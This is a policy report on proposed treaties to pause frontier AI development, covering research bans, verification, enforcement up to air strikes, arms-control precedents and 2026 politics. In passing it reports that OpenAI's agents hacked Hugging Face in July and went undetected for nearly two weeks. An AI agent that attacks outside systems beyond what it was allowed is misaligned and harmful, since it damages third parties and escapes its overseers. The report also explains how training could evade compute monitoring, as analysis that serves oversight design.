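### What the drafts would prohibit

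MIRI's draft restricts four kinds of research: better methods for training general AI systems, methods for spreading training over many sites, better ways to make AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. Methods for spreading training over many sites would undermine inspections. MIRI summarises simulations by its researcher Robi Rahman in which a developer trains with more than 10^26 FLOP on under $4 billion of hardware, split into groups too small to require monitoring.

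The draft divides restricted research into "controlled" work, which may continue under supervision, and "banned" work, which countries could not fund, host, teach or publish. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general capabilities. Developers also could not use a newly invented training method on large clusters until the treaty's technical body had accepted it for the draft's list of approved techniques.

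PauseAI is more tentative, saying that governments "should consider" limiting the publication of training algorithms and of improvements that make existing models more capable when they run. Limiting publication would slow the spread of new methods, but the company that discovered one could still use it. Secrecy could also make the compute threshold harder to maintain, because regulators would not know how much more efficient training had become. PauseAI suggests using the same methods that governments use to ban illegal pornography. Software can recognise copies of a known image, but algorithms are harder to detect because a programmer can rewrite one to look nothing like the original.

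PauseAI would also consider limits on hardware, including chip design, the machines that print circuits, and newer technologies such as photonic and quantum computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. That is slower than most estimates for algorithms, but it compounds to a factor of 190 over 20 years. More efficient chips would also use less electricity, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide.

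Limits on hardware would be easier to enforce than limits on algorithms, because making chips requires a factory, while a researcher can work on an algorithm at home. Scher suggests working with the three main suppliers of chip-design software (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens) and with the few companies that make advanced chips. Inspectors could also take finished chips apart to see whether they had improved.

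### Who would draw the line

In MIRI's draft, a Research Controls division with a representative from each member country would decide which research is controlled and which is banned, and could change the definitions as the field changed. The head of the technical body would have the same 30-day emergency power over these definitions as over the compute limits, so a research project could become illegal overnight.

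This body would have a lot of discretion, because the draft restricts research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, and scientists often can't tell in advance what their work will lead to. The treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies defines frontier methods more concretely. Its definition includes network designs, training algorithms and ways of selecting data, but excludes techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. This makes it clearer which research is restricted, but some ways of getting better results from an existing model would still be allowed.

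PauseAI doesn't say who would decide what researchers may publish. The agency it proposes would approve training runs and deployments, but its listed duties do not include reviewing papers.

### Keeping track of the researchers

Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the American securities regulator, which pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty organisation would need another source of money, since a government caught cheating might refuse to pay.

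Known AI companies would be easier to monitor. Software could scan their code and experiment logs and alert inspectors only to suspicious work, which would protect most trade secrets. Auditors from the United States and China could work inside the riskiest organisations. Inspectors could also interview researchers, with an official from the researcher's country present to prevent abuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

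Scher also recommends checking the code of every permitted training run for unfamiliar methods. A secret group with a new algorithm would probably want to use it on a large cluster, where inspectors would notice that it was unpublished. These checks would not catch a group that had enough hidden chips.

MIRI thinks monitoring researchers is feasible because few people can advance the frontier. It estimates that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the total. If 50,000 people each needed one interview a year and each interviewer could do 200 a year, the treaty organisation would need 250 interviewers. A government would also struggle to recruit many famous researchers for a secret project without anyone noticing their absence. But the next important idea could come from someone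 nobody was monitoring, especially if it came from outside the current approach to AI.

Most researchers would presumably obey the law, and investors would stop funding illegal work. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. If required compute had been falling threefold a year and progress were proportional to effort, a cut to 10% would stretch the time for a tenfold fall from 2.1 years to 21. If it had been falling 60-fold a year, a tenfold fall would take under six years after the same cut. Progress could also slow by less than effort did, because the remaining researchers might pick the most promising ideas first. Criminal law would do little to deter a government that runs the secret project itself.

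### When AI systems do the research

The small number of experts helps inspectors only as long as people do the research. The frontier-company employees who called for tools to pace AI in July 2026 wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", according to the text reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Clark. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* finds empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but says that how much this would speed up AI development is less well understood. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effects as uncertain, partly because the usual benchmarks may not reflect what AI systems do in real laboratories.

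A secret project today needs both experts and chips, but Scher expects it will need only chips once AI systems are good enough at research. A government could then run a thousand copies of a model instead of hiring a thousand top scientists, which would be noticed. There would be no scientists to give interviews or defect, and the few people who maintained the computers might not know what the models were working on. *The Closing Window* puts the parameters of the best openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. If a developer released a model that could do AI research, governments could not reliably recover every copy.

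Scher suggests preventing developers from training models that can do AI research. For example, a treaty could limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score low on tests of AI research. But these limits and the monitoring of declared chips wouldn't cover a hidden cluster, and testers can't yet determine the most a model can do.

AI systems doing the research would still have to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips might slow them down, but experts disagree about how much. Governments could also monitor AI systems more closely than they could decently monitor people. But if existing models could already do much of the banned research when a treaty came into force, governments would have to monitor how those models were used from the first day, including on small clusters that MIRI's current draft would leave unmonitored.

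### Speech, software and safety research

An American research ban would probably be challenged in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) predicts that judges will find that the First Amendment protects the development of language models or their output, though this isn't certain. Courts have upheld restrictions on software that gave investment advice and on software for making untraceable "ghost guns", because the government had an interest in regulating what the software did. A ban on running certain experiments would fit that reasoning better than a ban on publishing their results. PauseAI's limits on publication might therefore be harder to defend than MIRI's limits on experiments, but MIRI would also prohibit publishing and teaching banned research.

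Freedom of inquiry is also a concern in countries whose courts would not block restrictions on research. Scher warns that governments could misuse the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. An official searching a scientist's files for forbidden algorithms could also read everything else in them. Whistleblower schemes carry much less of this risk than monitoring software on researchers' computers, which is a reason to rely on such schemes first.

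AI research is also hard to separate from ordinary programming. FlashAttention, one of the innovations on Barnett's list, produces the same mathematical result as earlier code but uses the chip more efficiently. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation to test. An engineer trying to reduce a chatbot's electricity bill might discover something that also makes training cheaper. Banning all such work would affect much of the software industry, but allowing it would let some algorithmic progress continue.

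Safety research can also improve AI capabilities. Alignment researchers helped develop training on human ratings to make models follow people's wishes, and Barnett includes this training among the techniques that have made AI more capable. A treaty that banned every safety method that also improves capabilities would delay the research needed to end the pause. MIRI's "controlled" category could let safety researchers continue under supervision, but someone would still have to decide whether a method's contribution to safety justified the extra capability.

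Finally, no treaty can erase existing knowledge. Developers have published all 36 of Barnett's innovations, and thousands of employees know methods that their companies have kept secret. A secret project could combine these without inventing anything, so governments would have to set the compute threshold low enough to account for all existing knowledge, including whatever leaks later.

### What earlier restrictions achieved

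| Restriction | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| American nuclear secrecy, from 1946 | Weapon designs and the production of nuclear material | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and several other countries followed |
| American export controls on cryptography, eased in 1996 | Encryption software, which the government classed with weapons | Strong encryption spread around the world |
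| The Asilomar conference, 1975 | The riskiest experiments on recombinant DNA | Scientists largely complied, and authorities relaxed the rules as experience grew |
| Limits on human cloning, since the 1990s | Creating a cloned baby | No confirmed birth, though scientists have cloned monkeys and human embryos |

The United States treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it was conceived, even if a private citizen came up with it. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy was constitutional, and the magazine published the article. Secrecy probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but so did the need for enriched uranium or plutonium, which even a perfect design doesn't remove. Better algorithms, by contrast, reduce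 the number of chips a secret AI project needs.

Human cloning, which the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter cited, is a more encouraging precedent, but countries and companies have less incentive to pursue it. A cloned baby brings no military advantage or large profits, and most attempts to clone animals fail. The scientists at Asilomar gave up little, because they expected to resume their experiments with suitable precautions, whereas AI researchers would have to abandon some of the most profitable work in the world, possibly for the rest of their careers.

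Cryptography is the closest parallel, because it is also mathematics that anyone can write down and that many businesses wanted. American controls delayed its wider use but could not prevent it. Delay might be enough for an AI treaty if governments lowered the compute threshold faster than methods improved, and found most of the chips before a secret project needed only a few.

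## What happens when a state cheats or refuses to join

If a country broke the treaty or never signed it, MIRI's plan would let members cut off its chip supply, impose sanctions and, if nothing else worked, sabotage or bomb its data centres. PauseAI wants every country to take part, but its 2024 proposal includes no penalties. MIRI's approach could probably stop a small country without chip factories. It would be much weaker against China or the United States, so the treaty needs both to join willingly.

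### Every country, or enough of them

In its October 2024 proposal, PauseAI wanted all 193 UN member states to sign, which would have let any one of them hold up the treaty by refusing. If each state independently had a 99% chance of signing, the chance that all would sign would be only about 14%. Near-universal membership is possible but slow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but China and France joined only in 1992, 22 years after it entered into force. A treaty for UN members would also leave out Taiwan, which has no UN seat but makes most of the world's AI chips.

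PauseAI dropped that requirement in its February 2025 version. It called instead for a new, faster way of making treaties that would include the United States and China and give no single country a veto, though it still wanted "buy-in from all countries". In the April 2026 version, PauseAI gave smaller countries a reason to join by proposing that a large enough coalition of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman AI system, even a safe one, if they objected to its instructions or values.

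MIRI would begin a treaty with the United States and China and let other countries join later. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The two countries could therefore start a pause, but they would need others to join to sustain it for decades. In *pause world*, Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, calls even a treaty between those two countries a strong base for expanding the pause.

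For Taiwan, MIRI suggests copying an existing arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Beijing could accept similar inspections of TSMC without recognising Taiwan as a state.

### How a coalition would deal with holdouts

In a reply to critics, MIRI argues that a coalition can hold without worldwide membership if it controls chips, factories and access to cloud computing. Only members could own AI chips or the machines that make them. If the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, MIRI thinks an outsider would find it virtually impossible to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. The chips a holdout already owned would gradually break or become obsolete. It could not rent computing power from members instead, because members would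 have to check what ran in their data centres.

Expertise is harder to contain than hardware, and MIRI worries that a few researchers could greatly help a holdout state by moving there. Its proposed ban on research would therefore apply to citizens of member states even when they are abroad, and a researcher who emigrated to continue such work would risk arrest. MIRI also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for a holdout to hire.

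MIRI expects most countries to join because members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs of monitoring. Holdouts would face trade restrictions, including bans on selling their AI services to members. Without such bans, companies outside the treaty could undercut companies that obeyed it, which would then lobby their governments to leave.

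This seems workable against a country that depends on imported chips, but China is building its own supply chain and already has a large stock of chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling implies that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If China stayed out of the treaty and 90% of those chips broke down or were busy with other work, the remaining 200,000 could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about five months at the speed used earlier in this report. If a chip lasts five years, China would need to make only 40,000 H100-equivalents a year to maintain a stock of 200,000, which a chip industry well behind TSMC could manage.

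Cutting off chips to a holdout like China would slow it but not stop it. Sanctions would also hurt the countries that imposed them, since China is a major trading partner of nearly every country. Few governments would want to attack a nuclear power. MIRI assumes in its argument about holdouts that China has joined, and calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips do so. A coalition without the United States would be weaker still, because American companies design most of the chips.

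### From suspicion to air strikes

MIRI's draft sets out what members may do about a suspected violation. The table lists the steps from mildest to most severe, but a government could skip some of them in an emergency.

| Step | What could happen | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A government, a whistleblower or the treaty's technical body reports signs of a violation | Nobody |
| Consultation | The accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days | The accused, by giving evasive answers |
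| Inspection | The accused must open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision | The United States or China |
| Loss of chips | The Council orders the accused to give up AI hardware | The United States or China |
| Sanctions | The Council calls for sanctions, or members restrict trade, freeze assets and refuse visas on their own | The United States or China, but only the Council's call |
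| Sabotage | A member disrupts the project with a cyberattack | Nobody beforehand |
| Destruction | A member seizes the chips or bombs the facility | Nobody beforehand |

Consultation lets an innocent country clear up a mistake, but it also warns a guilty one. The five days for an explanation and the 24 hours before inspectors enter give a cheat six days, in which 10,000 hidden chips could do about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the limit for a whole training run. The cheat could also move its chips during the first five days, because officials may search departing vehicles only after the Council has called for an inspection. A government that feared this could ask for an inspection at once. The delay matters less if the project has few chips and needs months.

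If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring or the surrender of hardware. A country that refused would get no new chips, but it could keep using those it had, so this penalty would take years to have its full effect. Sanctions could hurt sooner. Members could also appeal to the UN Security Council, where Russia, France and Britain have vetoes as well as the United States and China.

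If American intelligence found a secret project in China, China could end the formal procedure by vetoing the inspection. The United States could still impose sanctions, sabotage the project or attack it, because the draft allows any member with credible evidence to take "Protective Actions". The procedure is therefore least useful in a dispute between the two countries most likely to build superintelligence.

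Under the draft, these actions must be necessary and proportionate, and governments should use them only as a last resort. The attacker must spare civilians where practical, may not annex territory or use the attack to change the regime, and must publish a statement that names the target and the conditions for stopping. The Executive Council reviews every action afterwards. But it needs consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

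### The duty to stand aside

Under Article I, members must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by other members to prevent superintelligence in countries outside the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no equivalent. Its Article I forbids nuclear powers from helping others get the bomb, but does not require anyone to tolerate action against a country building one.

Suppose a country outside the treaty starts a prohibited training run, and the United States hacks its data centre. China would not have to help, but it could not warn the target or sell it replacement chips, and it probably could not supply air defences. The draft doesn't define "reasonable", so members could agree that the word covers sanctions but disagree about whether it covers an air strike.

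Under Article XII, members also promise not to retaliate against a Protective Action that meets the draft's conditions. Such actions can target members as well as outsiders, so a government that signed would be agreeing in advance not to retaliate if another member bombed one of its data centres under those conditions. It is hard to imagine the US Senate consenting to this, or a nuclear power keeping the promise after such an attack.

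The clause also could not legalise an attack on a country outside the treaty. A treaty does not take away the rights of a country that never joined it, and the UN Charter overrides other treaties where they conflict. The Charter permits force in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. MIRI relies on self-defence and argues that the speed of the threat may justify acting first. Many governments reject that reading of self-defence. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop a future weapon, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack.

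### How often an alarm would be false

Before taking any of these steps, governments need to know how likely a suspicious finding is to be a real violation. Suppose analysts examine 1,000 suspicious buildings, 2% of which contain violations. Their test detects 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other buildings.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 18 | 2 | 20 |
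| Innocent sites | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged sites, about 27%, are real violations. The test is fairly accurate, but innocent sites are so much more common than violations that even a small error rate makes most of the flags false. A government that bombed every flagged site would hit 49 innocent sites and miss two violations.

A second test helps a great deal if it is independent and equally accurate. It would confirm about 16 of the 18 violations and wrongly confirm two or three of the 49 innocent sites, so about 87% of the sites flagged twice would be real violations. A third such test would raise that figure to 99%, but the three tests together would miss more than five of the original 20 violations. Looking at the same satellite picture again would not be an independent test, because the same cooling tower would mislead the analyst each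 time.

On-site inspection is the obvious second test, but under MIRI's limit of 20 inspections per country per year, inspectors would need more than three years to visit 67 sites in one country. So they would first have to rank the sites using other evidence.

Alarms also become less reliable when violations are rare. If only 0.2% of the suspicious sites were violating the treaty, just 3.5% of the flagged sites would be. After several years of false alarms, officials might start ignoring them all, including the rare real one.

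Governments have gone to war on a false alarm before. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over suspected weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors had been in the country for less than four months, had found no stockpiles of these weapons, and wanted more time. After the invasion, American investigators found none either.

### Could enforcement start a war?

Critics object that a treaty enforced by air strikes could cause the kind of catastrophe its supporters want to prevent. A nuclear-armed country that detected incoming missiles might not know whether they were aimed at a data centre or at its military command. Its leaders might also think the treaty was a pretext for attacking them. Even the threat of strikes would give countries a reason to put data centres underground or inside military bases, where they would be harder to inspect.

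Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, that leaders who understood superintelligence would avoid building it just as they avoid starting a nuclear war. They accept that a leader might defect if he thought AI had a 95% chance of bringing wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. For such cases, they want the major powers to make it unmistakable that they would respond with force, so that nobody miscalculates. If a country continued anyway, they think limited military action, or even a war, would be justified to save the human race.

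A threat deters only if the other side believes it, and that belief depends on how dangerous each government thinks the project is. Suppose a government believes that a rival's project has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, while bombing it has a 5% chance of starting an equally bad nuclear war. If bombing were sure to stop the project, the government would prefer to attack, but it would not if it put the project's risk at only 2%. A rival that wrongly assumed the lower estimate would keep building and be bombed. Public statements can reduce such mistakes, but governments also bluff.

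In its summary of the agreement, MIRI gives another reply that does not depend on perfect signals. It argues that states that come to fear superintelligence may attack each other's projects with or without a treaty, but that the treaty would first give them inspections and a way to settle disputes. A race also carries a risk of war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers an American government project to build superintelligence, and its list of possible failures includes a Russian threat of nuclear war and an escalation between the United States and China.

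The reply is convincing if leaders are already frightened enough to consider an attack. If they aren't, a clause authorising force creates a new danger. Recent experience is little help in judging which risk is larger. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Sabotage without a treaty

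*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes deterring rival states by threatening sabotage instead of negotiating a moratorium. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the world with superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to disable the project with cyberattacks or strikes on its data centres. The threat would mainly deter fully automated AI research, which the paper calls intelligence recursion, and ordinary AI development could continue. The strategy also includes keeping AI chips and dangerous AI systems from terrorists and other rogue actors, and staying competitive, partly by making AI chips and drones at home.

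Hendrycks and his co-authors dismiss a moratorium. Militaries want some of the capabilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. Without verification, they write, a treaty would be "toothless", and without the threat of force states would break it. This is a fair criticism of a voluntary pause, and perhaps of PauseAI's proposal, which includes inspections but no penalties. It applies less to MIRI's draft, which provides for both inspections and the use of force.

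Hendrycks and colleagues also explain why a threat might be needed. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Persuading such officials that the technology is dangerous would not be enough to stop them. By contrast, before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than about a three-in-a-million risk of setting the atmosphere on fire.

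| | MIRI's agreement | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | Training above fixed limits, and some research | A bid for dominance, as rivals judge it |
| How a suspicion is checked | Consultation and inspection, then intelligence | Intelligence only |
| Who must agree first | The United States and China | Nobody |
| How it ends | When the Council lifts it | When one side thinks it can no longer be stopped |

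Governments could begin practising deterrence immediately, without negotiations or a Senate vote. But they would have no agreed limit on AI development, and a government that suspected another of crossing one would have no inspectors to send. If it acted on a first alarm like the one in the example above, it would be wrong almost three times out of four.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence works only if each government believes that going ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation. Deterrence is also likely to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms make a dangerous project smaller and harder to find. The paper concludes that eventual escalation seems quite plausible if rivals keep threatening each other. But it argues that a race would also increase the nuclear risk, and it does not determine which risk is greater.

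Sabotage delays a program but doesn't change the target's ambitions. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly created by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and went on to enrich far more uranium. An AI developer with backups could recover faster, since its most valuable product is a file that can be copied.

### What arms control has achieved

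North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992, inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their measurements, and the IAEA asked for a special inspection. North Korea responded in March 1993 by announcing that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. It finally left in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The inspectors had detected the discrepancy, but nobody could make North Korea comply. Sanctions failed, and an attack would have risked a North Korean bombardment of Seoul, which is within artillery range of the border.

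MIRI proposes making withdrawal much harder. A country that withdrew would have to give up its large chip clusters, and it would remain a legitimate target if it later tried to build superintelligence. But a government that had decided to race might keep its chips. If it ran 10,000 of them through the year of notice, it could do 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 100 times the limit. MIRI therefore mentions stronger options, such as off-switches that let the United States and China disable each other's clusters, or moving important clusters to third countries that could confiscate them.

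The Non-Proliferation Treaty counts as a success even though India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons, because the world has so far survived a few extra nuclear powers. MIRI thinks a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so the treaty it proposes would have to stop every attempt to build one.

**Biological weapons.** The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The convention had no inspectors. Other countries could complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

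Much of what outsiders learned about the Soviet biological weapons programme came from defectors, which supports MIRI's plan to offer whistleblowers asylum. One defector, Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, said he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. Inspections could have corrected that mistake and exposed the Soviet laboratories. A large AI project should be easier to find than a germ laboratory, because it needs scarce chips and a lot of electricity. But a small team can do research on algorithms in an ordinary office, and a state could hide that work as the Soviet Union hid its weapons programme.

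The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members and its own inspectorate. By 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another, but none ever has. Perhaps governments do not want to reveal their intelligence sources, or fear that inspectors would find nothing and so clear a guilty country.

MIRI modelled its challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it. MIRI's draft requires every Council member to consent to an inspection, so the United States or China could block one alone, which no country can do under the convention.

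Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 because the United States was threatening air strikes. It gave up most of its stockpile, about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but had not declared everything. Investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin again in 2017. Chemical inspectors can look for residues, which may survive in soil for years, but an AI developer can delete a model within minutes and keep a copy on a portable drive.

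The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and each inspected the other's sites. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating. Both countries had kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would have made little difference to the balance between them. A hidden AI project could matter far more if it produced a system that no one else could match.

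The United States and the Soviet Union could also take years to settle a dispute. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the two countries' 1972 treaty on missile defence. The Soviet Union denied the violation until 1989, then agreed to dismantle the radar, and the treaty survived. If AI training methods become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 700 during a six-year dispute.

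## How far public support has moved governments

As of early December 2026, the United States and China are not negotiating a treaty to pause frontier AI. For majority support in polls to lead to a treaty, supporters must organise, legislators must take up their demand, national leaders must agree to negotiate, diplomats must settle a text, and each country must ratify it. So far campaigners have organised marches and found sponsors for an American bill. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have begun to discuss the risks of AI, but not limits on training. The only draft treaties come from campaigners and researchers.

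### Marches of a few hundred people

More than 300 people marched through London in February 2026, from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta, to call on the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported that "hundreds" joined another Pause AI UK march in November to demand a pause and tighter regulation. One marcher called for an immediate moratorium on training larger systems, and another for international regulation to end an "insane race". The November count is too vague to show whether the movement grew after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July.

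On 14 November, five days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen, about 150 people protested outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, according to an Agence France-Presse report on the Greek news site Enikos. HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race* puts the number at about 100. Stop the AI Race had announced rallies in about 20 cities, including Paris, Montreal and Berlin. If 150 people had protested in each city, the worldwide total would have been about 3,000.

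Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer who attended the San Francisco protest, made the common argument that no company or country can slow down alone. The protesters wanted a treaty between the United States and China, but it would prohibit only superintelligence, so governments could meet the demand in full without delaying the next version of ChatGPT.

The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s made a similar demand. In June 1982, up to a million people gathered in New York to call on both superpowers to freeze their nuclear arsenals. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the following year, by 278 votes to 149, but President Reagan opposed a freeze and never negotiated one. He did sign a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve. Even with one clear demand, majority support and crowds thousands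 of times larger than the one in San Francisco, the campaign won over legislators long before it had any visible effect on the president.

PauseAI says a European legislator agreed with the group but told it that action needed public support. This is the campaigners' own account, and a politician might say this just to end a meeting politely. If the legislator meant it, favourable polls are probably not enough, and politicians also want to see letters from constituents or a rival winning votes on the issue.

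### What legislators have done

ControlAI lobbies lawmakers in Britain and Canada. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians, about 7% of the roughly 1,450 members of both Houses, had backed its call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The statement they supported did not ask for a pause. Lawmakers in either country could help build a coalition for a treaty, but most of the companies the treaty would have to stop are American or Chinese.

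The most ambitious national proposal is the Sanders–Casar bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. He introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. Both versions were still in committee when The Standard published *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026).

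The House version covers AI systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same limit as PauseAI's. The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not already released. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face prison, others could face a ten-year ban from the industry, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

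This would be a real pause, but it would end once a department had its staff and its rules, whether or not anyone had shown that alignment methods work. A president who wanted development to continue could quickly fill the posts with people who would write lenient rules. A president who refused to set up the department at all would prolong the pause.

The sponsors also seem to have narrowed the permanent ban. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, uses the broad "match or exceed" definition. In the release on the bill's introduction, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the definition requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains, which leaves room for human-level AI. Both texts also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, however it performs on other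 tasks. Casar says in the release that the bill would halt AI that develops new AI in place of people, so it would restrict some research as well as training.

The bill is much weaker on a treaty. Its call for international agreements would set American policy, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. But Congress can't conduct the talks, so Trump could raise the subject with Xi once, accept a refusal and claim to have complied.

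The Los Angeles Times reported that several employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, but said it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" and argued that more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. The sponsors would reply that existing systems already provide some of those benefits.

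Most other proposals in Congress ask for much less:

- The Stop Rogue AI Act, from a Democrat and a Republican in the House, would have a federal standards institute publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents, according to Common Dreams.
- A bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders in September to speed up existing bills on AI oversight, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports.
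- Casar and other House members asked the Speaker to schedule hearings with the chief executives of AI companies, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar.

Sanders had tried a different approach in March, with a bill to stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, 2026), which later received his superintelligence bill too.

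Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who helped introduce the House bill, wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence to be the party's priority from the first day. The sponsors will have to start again because unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

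However, a Democratic majority does not mean that a majority supports a pause. The party's leaders have not even settled who should handle AI. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their committees. A new cross-party caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen House members, but it also wants to preserve American leadership in AI. Its members are therefore unlikely to vote for a long pause by the United States alone, though they might vote for one that also bound China.

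### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen on 19 November. After the Washington summit, the two governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

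Such a channel could help if runaway agents from one country attacked computers in the other, because the victim's government could ask whether the attack was deliberate. But someone must notice an incident before anyone can report it, and Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July. The channel also doesn't limit what either country may build.

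In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi disagreed publicly about AI rules. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. China's foreign ministry reported that Trump also wanted cooperation, but its account described no agreed mechanism.

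Xi's position is closer to what treaty campaigners want, because he accepts that governments should make common rules. In July he called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai. But he did not propose that anyone stop training, and Chinese companies are still trying to catch up. A country that is behind also has a reason to want rules that would slow the leader, and Washington could easily suspect China of that motive.

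Trump and Xi did reach one understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Biden and Xi had made a similar agreement in 2024, but only for the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader but hard to check, because a general who approves hundreds of targets an hour on a computer's advice would still count as involved.

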